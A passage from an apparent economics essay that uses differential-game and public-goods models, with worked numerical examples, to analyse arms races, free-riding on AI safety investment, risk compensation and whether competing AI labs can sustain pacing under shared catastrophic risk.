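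| If the countries start level | Investment per year | Long-run stock | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 6.67 | 66.7 | 22.7 |
| Markov perfect equilibrium | 1.46 | 14.6 | 1.6 |

In all three cases, neither country gets the lead it wants, which accounts for a loss of 0.5 a year. The rest of the loss comes from investment. When the countries react to each other, the loss from investment falls by about 95 percent, even though neither has promised anything. The abstract of van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's published version states the general result that monitoring leads to lower levels of arms and higher welfare.

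The effect is smaller when weapons are more expensive relative to the stakes. If investment were 100 times as costly, each country would invest 0.067 a year in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.056 in the Markov perfect one, only 16 percent less. The two equilibria also move closer together in Reynolds's model when responding is expensive.

Multiple equilibria are also a problem. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw find several quadratic solutions and keep the only one that gives properly concave value functions. They expect subgame perfection to leave a single equilibrium, but there may also be non-linear equilibria, as in Dockner and Long's pollution game.

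### Recovering Richardson's equations

Substituting the rule into the equation of motion gives

dKᵢ/dt = 0.537Kⱼ − 0.637Kᵢ + 1.46

This is Richardson's equation, with coefficients that come from the countries' goals and costs. The coefficient on the response to the rival is k, the fatigue coefficient is k plus the depreciation rate, and the grievance term g is proportional to the desired lead.

Simaan and Cruz (1975), in *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, had already shown that in a race with discrete stages and quadratic costs, countries playing closed-loop Nash strategies build up arms as Richardson's model describes. They proposed using the game to predict Richardson's coefficients, and suggested that a large nation could use such an analysis to decide how much aid to give smaller nations in an arms race. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw credit the same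 pair's *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint* (1975) with a feedback solution, whereas Brito had used open-loop schedules.

The runaway arms races that Richardson feared occur when the response to the rival is stronger than fatigue. Deriving the coefficients rules this out in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's equilibrium. Fatigue there always exceeds the response by the rate of depreciation, so stocks settle down. This result assumes that countries respond at once. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that a long enough delay can destabilise a related model.

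The open-loop paths also resemble Richardson's equations. With the numbers above, their coefficient on the gap is 0.647, larger than 0.537. An analyst who read this coefficient as the strength of countries' reactions would wrongly conclude that the countries following fixed schedules react more strongly.

### Building until a breakout fails

In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, weapons provide security but nobody can use them. Fearon adds the option to attack, which affects when a state can safely hold back. His states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If an attacker needs a given ratio of forces to win, each state stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(ratio − 1). That is one unit each if the ratio is 3, three if it is 1.5, and eleven if it is 1.1. As the ratio approaches 1, the stopping point rises without limit.

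Restraint is dangerous below this level. When the ratio is 1.5, a state that fails to build in any of the first three periods is certain to lose to its rival. The model has no lower, safer level that an arms control agreement could set, because a conquered state cannot punish the rival that cheated.

Fearon also considers wars whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, building costs half a state's income, conquest adds 80 percent of the loser's income to the winner's, and each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. A surprise attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 59 percent. When both states have two units, secretly adding a third gives a 60 percent chance of winning. When both have three, adding a fourth gives only 57 percent, so they stop at three.

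If a small advantage in arms matters more, the stopping point can rise to six units each. With the other numbers unchanged, Fearon's states would then rather fight immediately at even odds than pay for the build-up, so the prospect of an expensive race can cause a war before either side has provoked the other.

Building can discourage a rival when the two states have different aims. Suppose one wants territory and the other wants only security. If the security-seeker builds and the other does not, the would-be conqueror gives up. In the first of Fearon's five numerical cases, this happens at the outset with a probability of almost 99 percent. But if both have built once, the chance that the next change is a war rises from 0.15 to 2.5 percent in the first case, and from 0.5 to 46 percent in the worst of the five. Fearon's paper is a draft that describes some of this analysis as partial, so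 the direction of these results deserves more weight than the percentages.

### What the arms models assume

Rivals provoke each other largely because the payoff is quadratic. In the two-period example, a player that is level values its next unit at 3, and one that is 50 units behind values it at 53. A player therefore tries harder the further behind it falls, and never gives up. The payoff also has the odd implication that a player five units ahead would rather be three ahead, so it would benefit from getting rid of capability.

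Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw use the quadratic form as an approximation, which is exact if preferences are quadratic and technology is linear. The approximation is more reliable for small gaps than for large ones. They also assume that only the difference in weapons matters, so 1,000 against 997 is equivalent to 10 against 7. Fearon finds it hard to imagine a fight between armed groups in which this would be true, and uses the ratio instead.

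A second limitation is that the desired lead m never changes. Doubling m would double investment in both equilibria without changing how they compare. But a build-up might frighten the rival into wanting a larger lead, which would be a further reason for restraint. Zou (2025), in *Strategic Arms Accumulation as a Stochastic Differential Game*, allows sudden jumps in how threatened countries feel and finds that these jumps can set off explosive escalation.

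Finally, nobody in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model can win. A rival's response matters only if the rival can still make it. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, study states that can invest in a technology to eliminate their rival. An AI lab or government that believed it was one training run away from an unassailable lead would have little reason to worry about provoking anyone, unless its rival could anticipate the run and respond in time.

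### When is an AI rival spurred on?

A more realistic payoff for competing labs may be a share of a fixed market. Suppose two labs divide $9 billion a year in proportion to their capability, and the leader has 100 units of capability while the laggard has 50. The laggard's next unit is worth $40 million a year. If the leader adds 10 units, this falls to $38.7 million, which weakens the laggard's incentive to build. If the laggard adds 10 units instead, the value of the leader's next unit rises from $20 million to $21.1 million, which strengthens the leader's incentive. The leader then has a reason to build more than it would with open-loop schedules, and the laggard has a reason to hold back to avoid provoking the leader. When the labs are level, a small change by one has almost no effect on the value of the other's next unit.

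The answer also depends on whether going faster costs money or adds risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use shares of a prize as their leading example in *Racing to Ruin*, but in their model going further raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Because a firm's whole profit is at stake, it cares about the percentage gain from its next unit. They assume that a rival's progress never lowers this percentage. For the laggard above, it rises from 1.33 to 1.38 percent when the leader adds 10 units, even though the gain in dollars falls. A lab that is falling behind could therefore become less willing to pay for chips and more willing to take risks.

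*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some support for the part about risk. In its two fullest regressions, an opponent's unsafe move was associated with about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. The effect of being behind was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two. These analyses were exploratory and came after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants also could not drop out or spend less, so the experiment could not show whether laggards give up.

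For governments, the military stakes may matter more than market share. Baliga and Sjostrom (2020), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that hostile moves are strategic complements if conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, so each side escalates because it distrusts the other. Otherwise they are strategic substitutes, and a tough stance can make the other side back down. A rival's progress is therefore likely to spur on a government that expects AI to give whoever strikes first a victory with few losses, but it may deter one that expects a ruinous conflict. One country's build-up could also discourage a foreign company while provoking that company's government to subsidise it.

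Recent restraint by AI companies does not clearly fit the idea of holding back to avoid provoking a rival. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has since postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Neither reason involves calming a competitor. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but they can do so without reducing their own training runs. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) describes companies that fear falling behind if they slow down alone, which suggests that they do not expect rivals to match their restraint.

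A rival might also not react at all. Smith cites the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who rejected the action-reaction view of arms races and thought that each country's arms policy followed its own internal imperatives. If an AI lab's investment likewise depends only on its funding and on how well its last model worked, its competitors gain nothing strategically by holding back.

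## Safety investment when a rival's safety protects you too

If one lab's AI causes a disaster, the other labs may suffer as much as the one responsible, so each lab benefits from safety work no matter who does it. This makes safety a public good, which economists expect people to undersupply because each contributor pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit. The shortage is usually worse when labs can react to each other, because a lab that adds to the common stock of safety today gives its rival less reason to add to it tomorrow.

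### Two labs and one safety stock

Take the two-period race again, but let xᵢ and yᵢ be player i's early and late investments in safety, and leave capability out for now. All four investments go into a single stock S, and player i's payoff, in millions of dollars, is

65S − S²/2 − xᵢ²/2 − yᵢ²/2

One more unit of safety is worth 65 − S to each player, no matter who invests in it. With open-loop schedules, each player invests until the next unit costs that much, so xᵢ = yᵢ = 65 − S. Each player invests 13 early and 13 late, and the safety stock S reaches 52.

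If the players can observe each other, late investment still satisfies yᵢ = 65 − S, but S now depends on what both did early on. Solving the two late conditions together gives

yⱼ = (65 − xᵢ − xⱼ)/3

For every three units that player i adds early, its rival later leaves out one. An early unit is therefore worth only two thirds of 65 − S to player i, and the condition for early investment becomes

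xᵢ = (2/3)(65 − S)

The solution is 10 early and 15 late.

| | Early investment | Late investment | Safety stock | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players maximise their joint payoff | 14.4 | 14.4 | 57.8 | 1,877.8 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 13 | 13 | 52 | 1,859 |
| Markov perfect equilibrium | 10 | 15 | 50 | 1,837.5 |

Reacting to the rival lowers the final stock of safety by only 4 percent, but it lowers early investment in safety by 23 percent. In the 385 example, reacting raised early investment in capability by 15 percent. In a race with both incentives, developers would tend to build capability earlier and safety later, so the period before stocks reach their final levels could be more dangerous than the final stocks suggest.

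Compared with the joint optimum, each player loses about 19 with open-loop schedules and about 40 when the players can react to earlier investment. Neither player can recover this loss by investing more on its own. If one invests 13 early instead of 10, each then invests 14 late instead of 15. The player that invested more early loses 5.5, and its rival gains 29.

### Public goods that build up over time

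Fershtman and Nitzan (1991) established this result in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* for contributions that accumulate indefinitely. In their game, everyone benefits continuously from a shared stock, payoffs are quadratic, and contributing gets more expensive the faster a player does it. The long-run stock is too small in the open-loop equilibrium and smaller still when players follow linear Markov strategies, because players who can see the stock free-ride on one another's future contributions as well as current ones.

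Suppose, for example, that each of two labs gains 100S − S²/2 a year from the shared stock and pays 50yᵢ² to invest at rate yᵢ. With a discount rate of 5 percent and depreciation of 10 percent, the long-run stock is 72.7 if the labs maximise their joint payoff, 57.1 in the open-loop equilibrium and 52.7 in the linear Markov perfect equilibrium. In the Markov equilibrium, each lab invests about 0.03 units a year less for every extra unit in the stock, a small reduction that lasts for years.

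The ranking holds under some changes to the model. In *Dynamic Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Fujiwara and Matsueda (2009) find the same ranking when contributions combine in a more general way than simple addition. In *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Dynamic Economy*, Marsiliani and Renström let contributors save as well as contribute. The ranking is the same in the ordinary case but reverses if people consume less privately as they get richer, which is hard to imagine for an AI lab.

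Their model also shows that adding contributors can reduce total provision, because each has a stronger incentive to make the others contribute when there are more of them. In one example, where capital earns a fifth of all income, total provision rises until there are four contributors and then falls as more are added.

### Rivals that match each other's contributions

Fershtman and Nitzan's result depends on the players using linear strategies. Wirl (1996), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, kept their game but allowed non-linear Markov strategies, and found some that leave the players better off than the linear ones.

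In the numerical example, non-linear rules can support a long-run stock of almost 66.7, compared with 57.1 in the open-loop equilibrium. Near that limit, each lab invests about 0.05 units a year more for every extra unit in the stock. A lab that lowers the stock by investing less therefore causes its rival to invest less too, which gives it a reason to keep the stock up. As in Dockner and Long's pollution game, the best of these outcomes approaches full cooperation as the players become very patient.

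These rules may not work at every level of the stock. Itaya and Shimomura (2001), in *A dynamic conjectural variations model in the private provision of public goods*, also find that players may match each other's contributions, but only when the stock stays within a suitable range. Jaakkola and Wagener use rules with jumps, which avoid this problem in the climate game, where the linear equilibrium is among the least cooperative. Their method also applies to public goods, with some changes of sign.

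So the extra free-riding that Fershtman and Nitzan found is closer to a bad case than to a typical one. Labs still might not do better, because matching a rival's safety investment is worthwhile only if each lab expects the other to match too.

Dockner and Nishimura, in *Private Investment of a Public Project?*, even find a case in which players contribute only if they can see the stock. The cost per unit is constant, and a player's own benefit from a unit never covers it. If players know only their own contributions, they give nothing. If they can see the total, there is a Markov perfect equilibrium whose long-run stock is efficient. With two identical players, the contributor's own benefit at that stock covers half the cost of a unit, and a rise in the other player's contributions covers the rest.

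This equilibrium looks fragile because each player is indifferent about how much to give and so has no incentive to follow the rule. Dockner and Nishimura's equations also imply that a stock slightly below the efficient level drifts further below it.

Patience can help without such a delicate balance. In Marx and Matthews's *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), players see only the total contributed so far. If they are patient, have similar preferences and have enough time, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project. But the strategies in these equilibria need not be Markov.

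### Contributions that nobody can take back

A player might also hesitate to contribute because others could use up the contribution. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2014) studies Markov equilibria in which any number of players divide their resources between private consumption and a durable public good. If players can turn the public good back into private consumption, a range of long-run stocks is possible, all of them inefficient, however patient the players are and however slowly the good wears out.

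If contributions are irreversible, the range of possible long-run stocks narrows to a single point as depreciation approaches zero. At any rate of depreciation, the highest of these stocks approaches the efficient level as players become more patient.

Irreversibility limits how far others can offset a contribution, because they can stop adding to the stock but cannot draw it down. If the stock barely wears out, they add almost nothing once it reaches its long-run level, so they have little to cut.

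The same economists tested these predictions in a laboratory study, *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016). Participants built up less of the public good when they could withdraw contributions than when they couldn't. They built too little in both cases, but more than Markov perfect equilibrium predicts.

A published alignment method, a technique for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is a nearly irreversible contribution because no lab can unpublish it. But a lab can quickly move researchers and computing power from safety to capability work. Even a published method depreciates if it stops working on more capable models.

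### Shared safety and private safety

The model with a single stock fits published methods well. If one lab works out how to detect deception in AI systems and publishes the details, its rival does not need to repeat the work. The model fits testing less well, because a lab that tests its own system for dangerous behaviour learns about that system's faults, and its rival still has to test its own.

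A lab's private testing still protects its rival if a disaster would harm both. Each lab therefore tests less than would be best for the two together, but it may still test more when the other does. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, a lab that cuts its own chance by 10 percentage points raises the probability that both avoid one by 5 points. If better testing lowers the rival's chance to 20 percent, the same cut raises that probability by 8 points. A lab thus gains more from its own testing when its rival is safer, which gives it a reason to test more when the rival does. In the sign table, this is the case where a developer does more safety work because its rival will respond with more.

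Much safety work benefits a rival only in part. A rival may learn from a published evaluation but still have to adapt it. Suppose that in the 65 example each player gets the full benefit of its own safety investment but only half the benefit of its rival's. For every 15 units that one player adds early, the other now invests two fewer, and each of those two is worth half as much to the first player as a unit of its own. Early investment is then 4 percent below the open-loop level instead of 23 percent. Halving the spillover cuts the strategic term, as a share of a unit's direct value, by four fifths, because it reduces both the rival's reaction and the effect of that reaction on the first player.

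The free-riding argument therefore applies to AI to the extent that safety work is shared. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory AI safety research probably has large spillovers and high upfront costs, so developers are likely to do too little of it. It suggests that compulsory insurance could help if the insurer were a mutual owned by the AI companies or a joint association of insurers, because buying cover would then amount to joining a research venture. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise proposes that labs collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

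A joint fund could fix each lab's contributions in advance, so that neither could cut back in response to the other. In the 65 example, this would raise the stock from 50 to 52. If the labs also chose the amounts together, the stock could reach 57.8. Neither change would do much for private testing, where such cutbacks are not the main problem.

### When safety work makes a rival go faster

A lab that fears causing a disaster may speed up once its systems are safer. To see how this affects total risk, suppose that the rival chooses its capability investment x after seeing the shared safety stock S. Each unit of capability earns it 12, investing costs x²/2, and a disaster would cost it 100. The chance of a disaster is Dx²/200, where the danger D is 4 with no safety stock and halves with every unit of S. The rival's expected payoff is

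12x − x²/2 − Dx²/2

which is highest when x = 12/(1 + D).

| Safety stock | Danger D | Rival's capability investment | Chance of disaster | Chance if investment stayed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 18% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 16% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 9.6 | 11.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 10.7 | 7.1% | 1% |

Adding safety raises the risk until D falls to 1, then lowers it. While D is above 1, the rival holds back mainly because it fears a disaster, and safety work reduces that fear. Once D is below 1, the rival holds back mainly because of the cost of investing, which safety work does not affect.

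A lab that could raise the stock from 1 to 2 expects the risk to halve, from 16 to 8 percent, if it takes the rival's investment as fixed. If the rival can react, the risk rises to 18 percent and the lab also faces a more capable competitor, so it would rather not do the work even if it were free. At a stock of 3, another unit reduces the risk by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 8 if speed did not change.

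The same reversal appears in a model with more strategic detail. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state can deploy the most capable version it can build, deploy a weaker, safer version if it knows enough to build one, or wait until it has learned more. In their low-enmity example, one state starts ahead. If the most capable version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states wait, and they use a safer version if the trailing state catches up. Below about 17 percent, both deploy their most capable version immediately.

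With these numbers, cutting the danger of the most capable version from 21 percent to 16 percent raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Even cutting that danger to 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows, would leave the overall chance at about 5 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation, and they find it even when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

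The effect is less of a worry between bitter enemies, who may already be willing to use the most dangerous version. Making that version safer then simply lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that where enmity is lower, researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until those results would substantially reduce the danger. They could also work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead.

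In Gan's model, safety improvements still reduce risk, but by less than they would if labs kept to the same speed. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the three labs didn't speed up, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. The labs can offset only part of the gain because they are already racing hard, and each further increase in capability research adds less speed.

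In Gan's model, labs do not choose how much safety work to do, so the calculation leaves out a lab's incentive to do less when it expects its rivals to speed up. Models in which safety advances on its own, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, also leave out this incentive.

If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing only safety findings makes every lab's research less dangerous, but it does not remove the prize for arriving early.

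## Racing or pacing under a risk of shared disaster

A shared risk of disaster can also restrain investment in capability, if a developer that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier, and noted that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study whether two profit-maximising firms could keep to a safe pace without a government. With the numbers used below, they can do so if each reacts to the other, but not if both commit to schedules in advance.

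### A rising safety threshold

Each firm's capability K grows at a speed the firm chooses, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while a safety threshold S rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever either firm's capability is above S, both firms face a hazard rate λ of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Otherwise there is no danger. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until S catches up. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only further development is dangerous and that a firm cannot restart once it has stopped.

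Development costs nothing, and before any disaster firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αKᵢ − βKⱼ), where α is greater than β. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose time is measured in decades, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate r of 3 and a hazard rate of 0.75. A racing firm's progress then adds 20 percent a year to its own profit and takes 10 percent a year off its rival's, and both firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. A decade above the threshold carries a 53 percent chance of disaster. Both firms start at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 per decade.

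If both pace, which here means matching the speed of safety, they never face any danger. Profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so each firm's payoff is

1/[r − g(α − β)] = 1/2.5 = 0.400

or about four years of profit at today's rate. If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any moment, and each firm gets

1/[r + λ − (α − β)] = 1/2.75 = 0.364

Both firms would therefore prefer that both pace.

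### Pacing with fixed schedules

Fudenberg and Koh do not compare their equilibria with open-loop ones. The comparison below is a further step that uses results from their proofs.

Suppose that the rival has committed to pace forever, whatever happens. A firm that races against it gets the full benefit of its own speed, while its rival's progress costs it only gβ:

1/(r + λ − α + gβ) = 1/2.25 = 0.444

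This is more than 0.400, so pacing is not a best reply to a committed pacer. Mixtures of the two, such as racing for a while and then pausing, do no better. The payoffs to a firm when both sides follow fixed schedules are:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| Firm races | 0.444 | 0.364 |

These are the incentives of the original fast-or-slow game. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both firms race and end up with 0.364.

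Comparing the formulas for 0.400 and 0.444 shows when a committed pacer would not tempt its rival to race. Pacing is a best reply only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)α

The right side is the extra profit growth a firm gets by racing instead of pacing. In the example, this growth is 1, and the hazard of 0.75 is too low to outweigh it.

Joint racing is an open-loop equilibrium at any hazard when the firms start level. If one firm slows down, its rival still advances the frontier at full speed, so the danger stays the same and the slower firm only loses profit. Even at a hazard of 10, where joint racing is worth 0.083 to each firm and joint pacing is still worth 0.400, neither firm can do better by changing only its own schedule.

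Above a hazard of 1, both firms racing and both firms pacing are open-loop equilibria. At a hazard of 1.25, for example, a firm whose rival is committed to pacing gets 0.364 from racing and 0.400 from pacing. The firms are then in the second fast-or-slow game, where each prefers to go slow if the other does.

### Pacing with reactions

In the Markov version of the model, each firm sees the other's capability and can change its speed at any time. Under the strategies that Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. When the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold and pace if they are on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety arrives, but if they are too far above it, they race. A firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it, given that its rival will race to catch up.

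Under these rules, the 0.444 is no longer available. As soon as one firm speeds up from the threshold, the other is behind and starts racing too. The firm that broke away gets 0.364, so it would rather have kept pacing for 0.400. In general, pacing can be an equilibrium when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

This cutoff is 0.5 in the example, compared with 1 when the firms commit to schedules. The difference, (1 − g)β, is the profit growth a firm loses when its rival speeds up in response. It corresponds to the strategic term and has the same sign as in races where rivals provoke each other.

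The alternative is the racing profile, in which both firms race in every state. Theorem 1 of the paper divides the possible hazards into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the racing profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium, and in no Markov perfect equilibrium do level firms on the threshold pace forever. A firm that races can guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing, because its rival can go no faster than it does, and at these hazards joint racing pays more than pacing.
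- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the racing and pacing profiles are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

In the example, the comparison with open-loop equilibrium is as follows:

| Hazard rate | Pacing, open-loop | Racing, open-loop | Pacing profile, Markov | Racing profile, Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
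| From 0.5 to just below 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Reactions make the clearest difference in the middle row, where they make pacing possible but not certain. A firm that expects its rival to race in every state will still race.

The "No" in the last row is weaker evidence that reactions prevent races. Markov strategies must be best replies in every state, including states where one firm is ahead, whereas the open-loop columns cover only a level start. A leader controls the frontier, so it can remove the danger by slowing down. Above a hazard of 1, a leader on the threshold would rather pace for a while than race, even if its rival never stops racing. The racing profile is therefore not a Markov perfect equilibrium, but an open-loop race that began with one firm ahead would fail to be an equilibrium for the same reason. Theorem 1 does not rule out some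 other Markov equilibrium in which level firms race.

Fudenberg and Koh also prove a result that covers all subgame perfect equilibria, including those where firms respond to past play. If g is above one half and r exceeds α, each firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster and so will not race forever. When this minimum is higher than the payoff from joint racing, permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium. The hazard may have to be very high for this to happen. With g = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the racing profile stops being an equilibrium above a hazard of 0.2. The guarantee rules out permanent joint racing at a hazard of 20, which would bring a disaster after six months on average, but not at a hazard of 5.

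### Who waits for whom

Whether a leader gains by slowing down depends on what its rival will do later. Suppose one firm is on the threshold at the original hazard of 0.75, and its rival is behind by 0.1, which is a year of development at full speed. If the leader paces, the rival will draw level in two years. Relative to its current profit, the leader gets 0.370 if both firms then pace, but only 0.350 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race again. Racing from the start would give it 0.364. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a similar case in which the hazard grows with distance from the threshold.

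With these numbers, the leader paces if its lead is worth no more than about 1.3 years of full-speed development. With a larger lead, it races forever, even though its rival would join it in pacing, because it would lose too much of its advantage before the two drew level. If the hazard were above 1, the leader would wait no matter how far behind its rival was.

Starting too late can also prevent pacing. If the two firms are level but above the threshold, they pause only if safety can catch up within about ten months. Otherwise, they would lose too much growth while waiting and be exposed to disaster for too long, so they race. The pacing profile is therefore an equilibrium from every state, even though the firms race from some of them.

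These results also qualify the case for committing publicly to caution. In the static model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety. In the model here, at a hazard of 0.75, a firm that commits to pace unconditionally leads its rival to race. The cautious firm then gets 0.267, less than the 0.364 it would get by racing too. A firm that wants its rival to pace should commit to pace only for as long as the rival does. Above a hazard of 1, an unconditional commitment would also work, because the rival's best reply would be to pace.

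Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. When one lab in the model adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace. If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the commercial prize is large enough relative to what they would earn without it, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's labs cannot respond to a breach, so the failure of the pledge is weak evidence about labs that can.

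### Can a bigger disaster deter a race?

More danger favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, the first to deploy takes almost everything, and a disaster harms both equally. Because a player would suffer the same harm whether it led or followed, that harm does not affect its choice between the two. A larger disaster therefore does not make the players wait, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

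The models differ mainly in what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes the opponent will accelerate by default, so a player that waits is still exposed to a disaster the opponent may cause. For the same reason, joint racing remains an equilibrium at any hazard when Fudenberg and Koh's firms are committed to schedules. In the pacing profile, a firm responds to the danger by holding back because its rival will hold back as well. Tan's result therefore applies best to races in which one side's restraint cannot bring about the other's, or in which a single deployment decides the outcome before anyone can respond.

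The risk compensation described earlier can also occur in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose the firms are pacing when the hazard above the threshold is 0.75, and researchers find a way to reduce it to 0.4. Pacing is then no longer an equilibrium, and if the firms start to race, the chance of disaster over a decade rises from zero to 33 percent. If they had already been racing, the same discovery would have lowered that chance from 53 to 33 percent.

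Research that makes the threshold rise faster has the opposite effect on incentives. If g increases from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5, because racing offers less growth over pacing. A hazard of 0.75 is then high enough for pacing even with fixed schedules. Each firm's payoff from pacing also rises, from 0.400 to 0.444.

The cutoffs are this simple only because the hazard jumps to a constant level above the threshold. If the hazard grows with distance instead, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make joint racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms. Patience then matters too, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to distance, faster safety progress never eliminates the racing equilibrium, even when g is close to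 1, because the distance then grows so slowly that racing firms face little danger for a long time.

### What memory adds

Stafford and Trager objected that Markov strategies leave out cooperation based on threats to punish. Fudenberg and Koh test how much this matters by allowing strategies that depend on the whole history. The simplest such strategy is a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until either deviates, and then both race forever.

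Their Proposition 3 allows more general profit functions but requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, where α is now the smallest proportional gain from a firm's own progress. Permanent pacing from a level start on the threshold is then a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point. With the exponential profits used here, this is the same as the condition for pacing in Markov strategies. So in this model, letting strategies depend on history does not make permanent pacing possible at any lower hazard. A firm can always secure the payoff from joint racing by racing, so no punishment can push it below that payoff. The Markov rule that a lagging firm races is already enough to deter a breach.

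Proposition 2 shows, however, that some history-dependent equilibria leave both firms better off than pacing does if r + λ is less than α. The firms take turns racing while the other waits, and each turn lasts until the racing firm reaches a profit target. If either firm departs from the plan, both race forever. Under this condition on r + λ, a firm's expected discounted profit grows during its own turn despite the risk of disaster, so the prospect of another turn makes waiting worthwhile.

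This condition fails in the example, where r + λ is 3.75 and α is 2. It would hold if the discount rate were 1.2 and the hazard 0.7. Pacing would then be worth 1.43 to each firm, and taking turns would be worth more than 5. Taking turns would even be worth more than racing together with no risk of disaster, which suggests that the result depends heavily on profits growing exponentially without limit. Taking turns also takes the firms above the threshold, but pacing would not. Others who would be harmed by a disaster may therefore prefer that the firms not find this more profitable form of cooperation.

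### Two firms, free development and safety from outside

The exponential profit function rules out some of the reactions described earlier. A given advance raises a firm's profit by the same proportion however far ahead its rival is, so a follower never gives up and a leader cannot discourage it by building early. The model therefore omits one reason a leader might break away from pacing, which is to drive the follower out through early investment.

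Fudenberg and Koh also assume that development is free. If racing cost money, a firm that slowed down alone would save some, so joint racing might not be an equilibrium at every level of hazard, even when the firms start level. The firms in their model count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lag between developing an AI model and deploying it makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival sees it.

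The model has only two firms, and more competitors could make restraint harder. In Gan's calibration, two labs would each devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, three labs 50 percent, and four or five labs 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. These figures assume that total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds its own danger, labs may do less capability research as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan's labs do not react to one another, so these results cannot show whether three or four firms could sustain pacing.

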